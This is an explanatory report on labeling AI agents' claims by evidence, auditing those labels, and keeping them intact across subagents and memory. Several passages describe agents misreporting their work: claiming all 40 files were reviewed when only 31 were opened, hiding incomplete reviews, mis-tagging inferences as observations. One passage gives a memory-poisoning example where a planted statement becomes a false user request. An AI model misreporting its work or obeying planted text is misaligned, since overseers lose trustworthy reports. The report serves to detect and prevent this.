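If the engineer wants a confidence figure, it should apply to one claim and come from a stated method. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared methods that ask a model the same question several times. In one method, another model estimates how strongly each new answer supports a claim in the original answer:

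confidence in the claim = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

Here m is the number of new answers, and each s is a support score from 0 to 1. If ten answers had an average score of 0.7, the claim's confidence would be 0.7. The researchers found that scoring individual claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences, which often contain several claims.

The agent could use this method for its opinion on whether a fault is critical, though the researchers designed it for questions that a model answers from memory. A model that makes the same mistake every time would also get a high score.

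### When the label is false

A model can write a false label as easily as a false claim. Suppose the agent had reported, "40 of 40 files reviewed. Verified: folder listing, 14:02." The listing is real, so this report looks better supported than the original claim, but it is just as false. A label therefore doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, and a false label looks the same as a true one.

A label that names its check is at least easier to disprove. The engineer can look at the 14:02 entry and see that it contains file names but no file contents. But this only helps if somebody looks, so it matters who assigns the labels.

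**The model labels its own claims.** Basu asked models to tag each claim with its category and receipt. About 92% of Claude's responses included the tags, as did 88% of GPT-4's and 85% of those from open-weight models. These figures don't measure whether the tags were correct. Basu's system treats an untagged response as having no evidence.

Basu acknowledges that a dishonest model could tag every claim as direct tool output. The receipts would still expose invented tool calls and wrong counts, but the system would be less able to spot an inference presented as an observation.

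The system's final ratings combine the tags with the receipt checks. Claims rated "fully verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, compared with 94.2% for "mostly verified" and 82.5% for "partial". These rates come from simulated responses with inserted errors, so they may not hold in real work.

**Software assigns labels from the log.** This prevents the model from choosing its own label, but fixed rules cover only some claims, such as which files the agent opened. Software that tries to judge meaning can make serious errors. Ozturk and Aydiner tested a score based on how many words a claim shares with its source. The score almost always ranked claims that the source contradicted above those it didn't mention. This is probably because a contradicted claim can repeat most of the source's words, such as a claim that a file allows 100 connections when it allows 10.

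They also built a program to detect contradictions. It caught 52 of 59 in a constructed test set, but on answers from a live system, the main version caught only 33 of 59 invented ones and wrongly flagged 46 of 137 clean ones.

Ozturk and Aydiner's standard applies labeling rules in order and labels a claim "uncertain" by default if no earlier rule fits. The rules skip any condition that needs a missing measurement. However, an answer can qualify as "probable" partly because of the model's stated confidence, so a model could improve some labels just by expressing more confidence. An agent's stated confidence shouldn't be able to raise the label on its claim.

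Labeling works best when it combines the agent's own labels, software checks and review by a person or a second model. The agent proposes a label for each claim and cites a log entry, but the claim stays "uncertain" until something else confirms the label. Software can confirm "verified" if a fixed rule shows that the entry settles the claim. For "inferred", a person or a second model has to judge the step from the entry to the claim. The agent can lower its own labels but can't raise them.

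The drawback is that some true and useful claims will remain labeled "uncertain" because no rule covers them and nobody has time to judge them. How strict to be depends on the stakes. Basu suggests that software for financial trading should block any response that contradicts its receipts, while an ordinary assistant could deliver it with a warning.

### Auditing the labels

Labels need occasional checking even when software assigns them, because the software's rules can be wrong. These checks should measure calibration, which is how closely the confidence stated for a group of claims matches the share of them that prove right. "Verified" doesn't come with a percentage, so the engineer's team first has to decide what failure rate it can accept, such as one in 100 verified claims.

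Someone then draws 50 "verified" claims at random, each from a different report, and opens the log entry each claim names. A label fails if the claim is false or the entry doesn't settle whether it is true. Counting the two kinds of failure separately is useful because a false claim could cause direct harm, while a true claim with the wrong evidence is a labeling problem.

Suppose three of the 50 fail. The failure rate in the sample is 6%, but the true rate could be quite different. A common way to calculate the plausible range is the Wilson interval:

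[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the failure rate in the sample (0.06), n is the sample size (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 2% to 16%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give a lower end below zero, which is impossible for a failure rate.

The team can conclude that the labels fail more often than its target of one in 100, but it can't tell whether they fail one time in 40 or one in seven. A larger sample would narrow the range. With 12 failures in 200, the rate would still be 6%, but the interval would be about 3.5% to 10%. Even if none of the 50 had failed, the true rate could be as high as 7%.

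In this example, 47 of the 50 labels (94%) proved correct. The engineer's original table had the same figure, but this one comes from a count and has a clear meaning. It describes "verified" labels in general, so it wouldn't show whether the agent had opened all 40 files in this review.

An overall failure rate can also hide a higher rate for one type of claim. Many "verified" claims are easy, such as the number of files in a folder. If ten of the 50 claims were about test results and all three failures were among them, the failure rate for that group would be 30%, with an interval of about 11% to 60%. The team could then sample more claims about test results.

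The "inferred" and "uncertain" labels need auditing too. For an "inferred" claim, the auditor checks the observations and the inference drawn from them. For an "uncertain" claim, the auditor looks for a log entry that would have settled it. If such entries often exist, the agent is hedging too much and giving its readers unnecessary work.

A model can help with the audit, but a person should check each failure before counting it. Kadaboina had three Claude models vote on whether short programs contained bugs. The models flagged 5% of the supposedly correct programs in one collection and 41.7% in another, partly because some of those programs had real defects that the tests had missed. An audit's results apply only to the agent, tasks and labeling rules it sampled, so the team should repeat the audit when any of them change.

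## Whether labels change what readers believe and do

Suppose the engineer's team has audited its labels and found them accurate. They still help only if seeing "uncertain" beside "none of the three faults is critical" leads the engineer to do something different. A label could affect the engineer in four ways, which researchers measure separately:

| Outcome | What it means for the engineer |
|---|---|
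| Perceived accuracy | How likely the engineer thinks it is that none of the faults is critical |
| Trust | What the engineer thinks of the agent in general |
| Reliance | Whether the engineer ships the release without opening the other nine files |
| Correct decisions | Whether the engineer ships sound files and holds back faulty ones |

Readers' beliefs, their reliance on the output and the correctness of their decisions don't always change together. For example, a warning that made the engineer doubt every report would reduce reliance, but the engineer would waste hours rechecking good work. The 2026 experiments below measure only beliefs and attitudes, so most of the evidence on reliance and correct decisions comes from older experiments.

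### What people take "high confidence" to mean

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight regular chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs in which a chatbot's answers about a medication came with a confidence label, a percentage or sources. The interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

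One interviewee thought a chatbot's high confidence meant it had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." An engineer who read "confidence 94%" this way would treat an invented figure as evidence of a check. "Verified" is harder to misread because it means that a check took place. A false "verified" label could therefore do more harm, since the reader would see no need to look further.

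The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. About 95% said they checked its answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. Those who checked mostly looked for information elsewhere online or read the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common methods.

### Small effects on belief and trust

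In their experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

Some screenshots had no indicator. The others had one of five:

- a label reading high or low confidence
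- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing the sources
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach", or one advising the reader to double-check

High and low confidence each appeared with both right and wrong answers, so the indicator did not show whether an answer was right. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 before learning whether it was right.

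| What differed | Average accuracy rating |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong answer | 3.78 or 3.63 |
| High or low confidence | 3.77 or 3.62 |
| Gardening, mathematics or medicine | 3.73, 3.75 or 3.60 |

The last two rows cover only people who saw a confidence indicator. High confidence and a correct answer each raised the rating by roughly 0.16 standard deviations, a small effect. High confidence seems to have raised ratings of wrong answers about as much as ratings of right ones, since the researchers found no sign of a difference.

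The type of indicator mattered even less. Before the reveal, people trusted answers with plain confidence labels or source icons slightly more than answers with percentages (d = 0.13 and 0.16), although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. Ratings of perceived accuracy did not differ reliably between any two indicators, or between any indicator and none.

People trusted medical answers less than gardening answers (d = 0.25) and mathematical ones (d = 0.15), whichever confidence indicator they saw. Warren and colleagues found no significant difference between topics in how much the confidence level affected perceived accuracy, although they write that the indicators appeared less effective on medical questions.

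The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the indicators no longer affected trust, and participants trusted right answers far more than wrong ones (d = 1.94). This is unsurprising, because someone who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs a label. The engineer seldom learns whether an answer is right before shipping a release, so the small effect measured before participants were told is the relevant one.

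Trust also fell more after the reveal among people who had seen high confidence, by an average of 0.57 points compared with 0.41 for low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may therefore be safer. Part of the difference may be because people who saw high confidence tended to start with more trust, so it had further to fall.

Each participant in this experiment saw only one answer, and none had to act on it. People might pay more attention to a label if a mistake would have consequences for them, or if they had learned from experience how often the label was right.

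### Showing the steps behind a claim

A label can also direct the reader to its evidence, as "Verified: folder listing, 14:02" does. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with a chatbot that analyzes visits to an online shop. In their main example, the chatbot reports that 31.30% of users abandon their carts. A reader who points at the number sees that the chatbot selected mobile visits from South Africa, found that 67.3% of them added something to a cart and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

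Each of the two experiments had 90 participants whose work involved data analysis. They rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw the linked steps, a third saw the program code behind the statements, and a third saw no explanation. All the statements in the first experiment were correct, and four of the ten in the second were wrong.

| | Linked steps | Code | No explanation |
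|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims, first experiment | 2.55 | 2.44 | 0.93 |
| Correct claims, second experiment | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Wrong claims, second experiment | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |

When claims were correct, people who saw linked steps believed them much more than people who saw no explanation, but not significantly more than people who saw code. When claims were wrong, people who saw no explanation thought most of them were probably right, people who saw code were undecided on average, and people who saw linked steps rejected them.

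However, the linked steps had an advantage because the researchers used red to mark each wrong claim and the step that conflicted with it, while people reading code had to find the mistake themselves. The result therefore shows that people believe a clear error mark with the evidence beside it, but not how much the linked steps would help on their own. Testing that would require showing some people the steps without the red marks and others the marks without the steps.

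The red marks were also always correct, so this experiment can't show whether readers would notice a wrong one. An automatic checker of agents' reports will sometimes mark a true claim as contradicted.

Trust moved in a different direction from accuracy. In the second experiment, people shown linked steps and red marks rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 0.77, compared with 1.80 for people shown code, although both groups read the same four errors. The lower rating is reasonable for a chatbot that gets four statements in ten wrong. But a company that judged its product by users' trust might decide to remove the marks.

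Law and colleagues note that they measured perceptions, not whether people made better decisions. For example, a reader may correctly reject "none critical" and still not know which file to open next.

### General warnings

Many chatbots display one warning for everything they write, such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared that line with a more thorough warning in an experiment on health information. Of 500 American adults, 116 saw only the usual line. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk of language models with an example conversation. Everyone then read the same five health conversations.

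The cards lowered trust in language models for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (d = −0.45). Cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. Explaining how models produce errors made no reliable difference.

The researchers also asked participants how confident they were in deciding when to use a language model for health questions. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw the cards trusted the models less but were no more confident about when to use them. In an exploratory analysis, the cards were associated with higher confidence among people who already knew more about AI.

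Zhou and colleagues didn't observe anyone making a decision, and people who feel confident about a decision may still decide badly. But the result is consistent with what the cards contained. The cards described what can go wrong with models in general, which doesn't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. A notice that "agents sometimes overstate their work" might make the engineer doubt every row of the report equally, when only some rows need another look.

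### Doubt about a particular answer

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people believed an answer less if it came with "I am not sure". In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such wording also changes what people do. In September 2023, they asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search tool, which got four of the eight right, and everyone could search the web.

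One group saw answers that expressed no doubt. For two other groups, half of the tool's answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group worked without the tool.

| | Agreed with the tool | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
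| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No tool | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Participants relied less on the tool and gave more correct answers when its output expressed doubt in the first person. Impersonal wording of doubt led to smaller changes that were not statistically significant. The group without the tool did about as well as the best group with it, which isn't surprising because the tool was wrong half the time.

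When the tool expressed doubt in the first person, people's ratings of its competence and honesty hardly changed (3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.90), but their willingness to depend on it fell from 3.25 to 2.91. Whether doubt appears to lower trust can therefore depend on which of these two aspects of trust a study measures.

The researchers placed the doubt at random, so it was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one. An exploratory analysis shows what it did to people's final answers in each case:

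| | Correct final answers when the tool was right | When the tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person doubt | Fell from 92.2% to 89.2% | Rose from 43.6% to 52.0% |
| Impersonal doubt | Fell from 94.8% to 83.1% | Rose from 32.8% to 48.0% |

Doubt made some people abandon right answers, but it saved more people from wrong ones. That balance depends on how often the tool is right. Let a be the share of its answers that are right. With the first-person wording, randomly placed doubt changes the share of correct final answers by

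8.4 × (1 − a) − 3.0 × a

percentage points. This is positive only if a is below about 74%. For the impersonal wording, the limit is about 57%. The limits are rough, because they assume that people would react in the same way to a better tool.

Agents' claims are often more reliable than that. In the real reports that Yang and colleagues used to test FaithDetector, about four claims in five were faithful. Labeling random claims in such a report "uncertain" would probably lead to more bad decisions than using no labels. The label helps only if a team puts it mainly on weak claims, so how the team assigns labels matters more than how it words them.

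Marking doubtful words within an answer has a similar drawback. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this on two sets of difficult questions, one from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Highlighting words with high model uncertainty reduced reliance on wrong answers, but people took longer. Warren and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that highlighting also made people more likely to reject correct answers. One possible reason is that a model's uncertainty can be about which of two words to use rather than about the fact.

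On the LSAT questions, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen improved people's choices about when to rely on the model more than highlighting did, and it didn't significantly slow them down. General warnings did better here than the health study would suggest, though the two studies measured different things. Bo and colleagues also found that people's confidence generally rose more when they had made the wrong choice about relying on the model, so readers' own opinions are a poor measure of whether a label helped them.

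### Sources and contradictions

An experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, comes closer to what a good label should achieve. They gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot. Some answers included an explanation, some included three links to sources, and some included both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot:

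| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so readers found the wrong answers more convincing than the right ones when they appeared without explanations or links. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but that reduction was much smaller when an explanation also appeared.

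This differs from the AI-search experiment described earlier, in which people only rated answers, and links raised their trust even when one of the links was bad. Here, people had to give their own answer, and the links were real and mostly accurate.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, although nearly everyone in the survey by Warren and colleagues reported checking answers at least sometimes. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked still got most answers wrong, but they were right more often (37.0% of the time) than people who had links but didn't click (24.2%). Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

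The explanations for three of the chatbot's wrong answers contradicted the answers. In one case, the chatbot said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions seem to have made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but there were only three, so the questions may account for some of the difference.

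Most readers still accepted an answer that they could have refuted by glancing at two numbers. This is a reason to state in the engineer's report that 9 of the 40 files in the folder were not opened, rather than list "40 files in the folder" and "31 files opened" in separate rows and leave the subtraction to the reader.

### What a missing label seems to mean

Labeling some claims can also make unlabeled claims seem more accurate. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 5,271 people to rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false news headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of those headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. Ratings rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true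 headlines.

These changes were tiny, but the rise for unmarked headlines was about a third as large as the fall for marked ones. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, the researchers put a red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines and asked people whether they would share them. The effects were larger. When no headlines were stamped, people said they would share 29.8% of the false ones. When some were stamped, people said they would share 16.1% of the stamped headlines but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. The stamps still reduced sharing of false headlines overall, to about 21%, because most of them were stamped.

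Reading something into a missing warning can be perfectly logical. Let q be the chance the reader gives a claim beforehand, and c the share of claims the reader thinks somebody checked. If every false claim that somebody checks gets a warning, and checkers make no mistakes, the chance that an unmarked claim is true becomes

q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − c)]

This is a simplified form of the researchers' model, which also allows for checkers' mistakes. If the engineer starts out 80% confident in a claim and thinks somebody checked half the claims, the engineer's confidence rises to 89% when the claim is unmarked. If somebody actually checked only one claim in ten, it should have risen to just under 82%. The error comes from overestimating how much was checked, which is easy to do when a report looks thorough.

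Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. They stamped three quarters of the true headlines "TRUE" and told participants that nobody had checked the headlines without a stamp. The implied truth effect slightly reversed, with the odds of sharing an unstamped headline about 20% lower than when no headlines had stamps.

Suppose the engineer's agent marks "none of the three faults is critical" as uncertain and leaves "the folder contains no other faults" unlabeled. The engineer may assume the second claim was checked, although it is just as weak. Labeling only doubts makes this mistake more likely, so a report should also label its verified claims and state at the top that nobody has checked the unlabeled ones.

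The headline experiments suggest that readers would doubt unlabeled claims a little more when other claims are labeled. That is acceptable for minor claims, but any claim on which a decision depends should have a label. The experiments didn't test work reports, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

### An experiment on agents' reports

None of the studies discussed here tests "verified", "inferred" and "uncertain" labels on agents' reports. Law and colleagues come closest by testing claims that a chatbot derived from data, but their red marks show that a claim is wrong, not how well a log supports it.

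A direct test would recruit people who regularly review agents' work and give them a set of reports with the logs. For each claim, they would accept it, look in the log or send the work back, and at the end they would decide whether to ship the release. Everyone would see the same reports, with different labeling:

| Group | What it sees |
|---|---|
| No labels | The claims alone |
| Words only | "Verified", "inferred" or "uncertain" beside each claim |
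| Words and evidence | The same labels, each with a link to the log entry and any inference from it |
| Doubts only | "Uncertain" where it applies, and nothing beside the other claims |
| General warning | One line at the top stating that agents can make mistakes |

The reports would need a realistic mix of true and false claims, and their labels would need to be wrong about as often as real ones are. If every label were correct, people who followed the labels blindly would look like careful readers. Including a few false claims labeled "verified" would show how many people stop checking when they see that word.

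The researchers could then measure all four outcomes. Participants would estimate the chance that each claim is true, which measures perceived accuracy, and rate their overall trust in the agent. Accepting a claim without opening the log would count as reliance. A correct decision would be shipping a sound release or holding back a faulty one. Participants would earn money for correct decisions and lose some for the time they spent, so that checking everything wouldn't be the best strategy.

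The analysis would have to measure acceptance of true claims and false claims separately. If labels reduced both equally, readers would have become more cautious but no better at telling which claims to doubt.

Suppose people accept 40% of false claims without labels, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. A standard calculation gives about 350 judgments of false claims per group if every judgment is independent, but one person's judgments tend to be alike. If each person judges six false claims and those judgments have a correlation of 0.2, each group needs twice as many judgments, about 700, which takes about 120 people. All five groups would need 600 reviewers, so it might make sense to start with the first three.

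A second session would be worth the extra cost. In the first, participants would have no experience of the labels. Before the second, the researchers would tell them which claims had been false, including the ones labeled "verified". The researchers would then see whether participants checked the right claims more often or started ignoring the labels.

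## Keeping labels attached when claims pass between agents

A label only helps readers who see it, and models may rewrite a claim several times before it reaches a person. On large jobs, a coordinating agent often splits the work among subagents, reads their reports, and writes its own for the user. It may also save notes to a memory, a store of text that later sessions can read.

Suppose a subagent reviews the engineer's 40 files and accurately reports that it opened only 31:

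| Who writes | Text | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent, to the coordinating agent | "31 files read, 9 not opened, 3 faults found" | Nothing |
| Coordinating agent, to the user | "31 files reviewed, 3 faults found" | The nine unopened files |
| Coordinating agent, to memory | "Files reviewed, 3 faults found" | The number of files read |
| A new session, a week later | "All 40 files reviewed, 3 faults found" | The truth of the claim |

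The first three texts are true, although two of them don't mention the nine unopened files. The last is false, but a checker that compared the report with the new session's log would find no contradiction, because that log contains a memory entry reading "Files reviewed" and a folder listing with 40 names. Only the subagent's log shows that nine of the files were never opened.

In the delegation experiment described earlier, agents that used subagents were less likely to disclose that a review was incomplete. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them.

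### How hedges disappear

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested what a model drops when it passes text along. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash received a short text and an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next agent. A fresh session of the same model then did the same with the result, and so on for 100 steps. The model then rewrote the final text for a person. The researchers ran 100 of these chains for each text.

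One text was an invented 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries. Of the 26 details the researchers tracked, an average of 8.8 survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived. Hedges were among the first details lost, with half missing after one step. This figure is rough, because only two phrases in the article counted as hedges. Agents usually pass a claim along two or three times, not 100, so the first few steps matter most.

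The researchers also wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hedged to extremely assertive. The originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0 to 10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps they had all moved close to 4.4, with the hedged texts becoming more assertive and the assertive ones less so. This is a problem for labels because a verified claim and an uncertain one would end up sounding much the same.

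About 200 people then read one hedged and one assertive text about sweeteners, either in the original or as the chain had left them. The table shows how much higher or lower they rated the passed-on versions on a seven-point scale:

| Rating | Hedged text | Assertive text |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | +0.64 | +0.90 |
| Trustworthy | +0.74 | +1.18 |
| Convincing | +1.04 | +0.52 |
| Appropriately confident | +1.02 | +0.76 |
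| Would use sweeteners | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Would share the text | +1.01 | +0.54 |

People found the passed-on texts more believable but were no more willing to use sweeteners (the fall of 0.40 was not statistically significant). But they were more willing to share the texts, and sharing spreads weak claims through a chain of agents and colleagues.

Some of the extra credibility may be deserved. The assertive text had become more moderate, and some of the originals were awkwardly worded, such as one that called sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar". Readers also noticed when too much was missing, and rated the passed-on news article as less informative than the original. Their score on factual questions about it fell from 81% to 42%. The study used only one model and one instruction. An instruction to keep every caveat might preserve more of them.

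### Claims in memory

Memory can also change who appears to have made a claim. He and Yu give the example of an agent that reads an untrusted document containing a planted statement that the user prefers to share data publicly. When the agent later condenses its notes, it records the statement in the user's profile. In another session, the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly," although the user never made that request.

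Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, measured what happens after a false claim gets into memory. Six agents worked for six rounds on invented scenarios and proposed claims for a shared memory, and a rule determined which ones were admitted. A separate model then answered a question using only that memory. The researchers repeated this with four families of models, including Claude Opus 5.

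When the memory held one false claim and no true one, the answering model repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases. This is unsurprising because the model had nothing else to go on, but a new session that finds only "Files reviewed" is in the same position. When the memory also held a true claim, the model gave the false answer alone in only 15% of 160 cases. All of those cases came from one type of scenario, but the result is still a reason to keep the subagent's original report in memory beside any summary of it.

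None of the rules in the test ever removed a claim, so all 1,695 false claims that got in stayed there.

The researchers had also told the agents to declare which memory entries each claim relied on. In the main set of scenarios, agents running on a small Qwen model made 78 claims without declaring any entries. Software can log which entries an agent read, but not which ones it used. A system that depends on agents to declare their sources will therefore miss some links between claims.

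### When two reports are one source

Two subagents' reports that the files are fine count as one if both rest on the same memory entry. He and Yu test for this by tracing each report back through its summaries to its original sources. If R₁ and R₂ are the sets of original sources behind two reports, the reports are independent only if

R₁ ≠ ∅, R₂ ≠ ∅ and R₁ ∩ R₂ = ∅

Two reports are independent if each has at least one recognized source and they have no source in common. Reports from two subagents that open the same file are therefore not independent. Their agreement only makes a misreading less likely.

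In *Concept-Grounded Attention*, Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026) tested whether models can apply a rule like this themselves. They invented companies, news outlets that reported on them, and a register showing which publisher owned each outlet. A claim counted as established only if outlets from two different publishers had reported it. They included this rule with every question they gave to three models with 72 to 122 billion parameters, none of them among the strongest current models.

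| What the models received | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|
| The news reports and the ownership register | 19% to 54% |
| A list of claims with their sources | 66% to 68% |
| The claims with their status already worked out | 0% to 5% |

Duggal and colleagues summarize the first two rows as models presenting single-source claims as established in 19% to 68% of the relevant cases, but the measure also counts answers that relied on a retracted claim or preferred an unconfirmed claim to a confirmed one. Models that received the list of claims relied on the retracted claim in almost every case that had one, which would account for about half of the errors in the second row.

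The low rates in the last row are partly a result of the test's design. The researchers had removed retracted claims from that version, so the models could not rely on them. They also used the same rule to set the right answers and to work out each claim's status, so the status was never wrong. With real sources it can be wrong, because common ownership is often hidden. The experiment still gives a good reason to have software work out a claim's status where it can and pass on the result, because models that knew the rule often failed to apply it.

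### Rules for passing on a claim

These findings, together with the label definitions, suggest five rules:

1. A label travels with its evidence.
2. A relayed claim keeps its first observer.
3. A summary takes the weakest label among the claims it needs.
4. Two reports from one source count once.
5. A verified claim lapses when its object changes.

Software should copy a claim's label and evidence into a separate field, since a model that rewrites the text may drop them. The field should also include the claim's original wording. Otherwise the coordinating agent could change "31 files read" to "files reviewed" and leave "Verified: 31 file-opening calls, 14:03 to 14:06" attached to a broader claim. If the meaning changes, the new claim needs a new label.

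A claim passed between agents should name the agent that made the original observation. For example, the coordinating agent should write "the review subagent opened 31 files", not "I opened 31 files". If it can look up the calls that opened those files in the subagent's log, the claim can stay "verified". If it has only the subagent's report, the claim is "uncertain", however many agents pass it on.

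A summary takes the weakest label among the claims it depends on. Suppose the coordinating agent wants to write, "The folder's only faults are the three listed." This depends on the text of the three settings (verified), the judgment that they are faulty (inferred) and the absence of other faults (uncertain), so the summary is labeled "uncertain". A narrower summary, such as "Three settings in the 31 opened files appear faulty", depends only on the first two and can be labeled "inferred".

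When a summary depends on several claims all being true, its label can be no stronger than the weakest of theirs, and may need to be weaker. If it depends on ten inferred claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But if either of two separate checks would be enough to establish a claim, the summary depends on only one of them and can take the stronger of their two labels.

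This rule is about how to count agreement. A single source can still be enough for some claims. For example, the log alone can show how many files the subagent opened.

**Lapsing.** If a colleague corrects file 17, the claim "file 17 contains a faulty setting" is still true of the version the subagent opened, but it is no longer verified for the current one. The summary "three faults" lapses too, because it depends on file 17. In He and Yu's similar treatment of withdrawn evidence, a claim keeps its support only if at least one complete set of its sources is still valid, so it can lose a source if the remaining ones are enough to support it.

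Under these rules, the memory entry might read:

"Of the 40 files in the release folder, 31 were opened, and the log lists the nine that were not. The review subagent observed this, and it was verified from the file-opening calls made between 14:03 and 14:06. Stored hashes identify the file versions."

A new session that reads this entry can see what is missing, find the evidence, and check whether any file has changed since.

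### What the rules cost

The new entry has 30 words, while "Files reviewed" has two. If ten subagents each make six claims, the extra 28 words per claim add up to 1,680. A model can easily process that much text, but few people would want to read it. Software can store the evidence once and pass along a short identifier, and the user's report can show labels only for the claims a decision depends on.

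Software can quickly copy a field or compare two hashes. Deciding which claims a summary needs, or whether two sources are independent, is harder and often takes a person or another model. The lapsing rule can also create unnecessary work. If someone edits a comment in every file, all the claims about those files lapse, even though no setting has changed. Tying each claim to the setting it describes would avoid this, but someone has to record which setting that is.

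A label can also make a model too cautious. One model that Duggal and colleagues tested tended to answer "unknown" when it should have named the claim and called it unconfirmed, even with the claim's status worked out. It asserted almost nothing false, but a reader would miss useful leads.

Strict rules about sources can keep out true claims as well as false ones. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, rules that required independent support admitted only 5% to 13% of true claims, along with 12% to 31% of false ones. Software that looked for similar wording caught exact copies but usually missed reworded ones. When the researchers gave one rule perfect information about which sources had copied others, it stopped every copy but still admitted a false claim in 95% of the cases where a second source had stated it independently.

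Often the easiest option is to do the missing work so that no caveat is needed. When a subagent reports "9 not opened", the coordinating agent should usually send it back to open those files before writing anything to the user. That takes nine tool calls. Keeping the gap visible through two summaries and a memory entry takes more effort, and the engineer still has to open the files.
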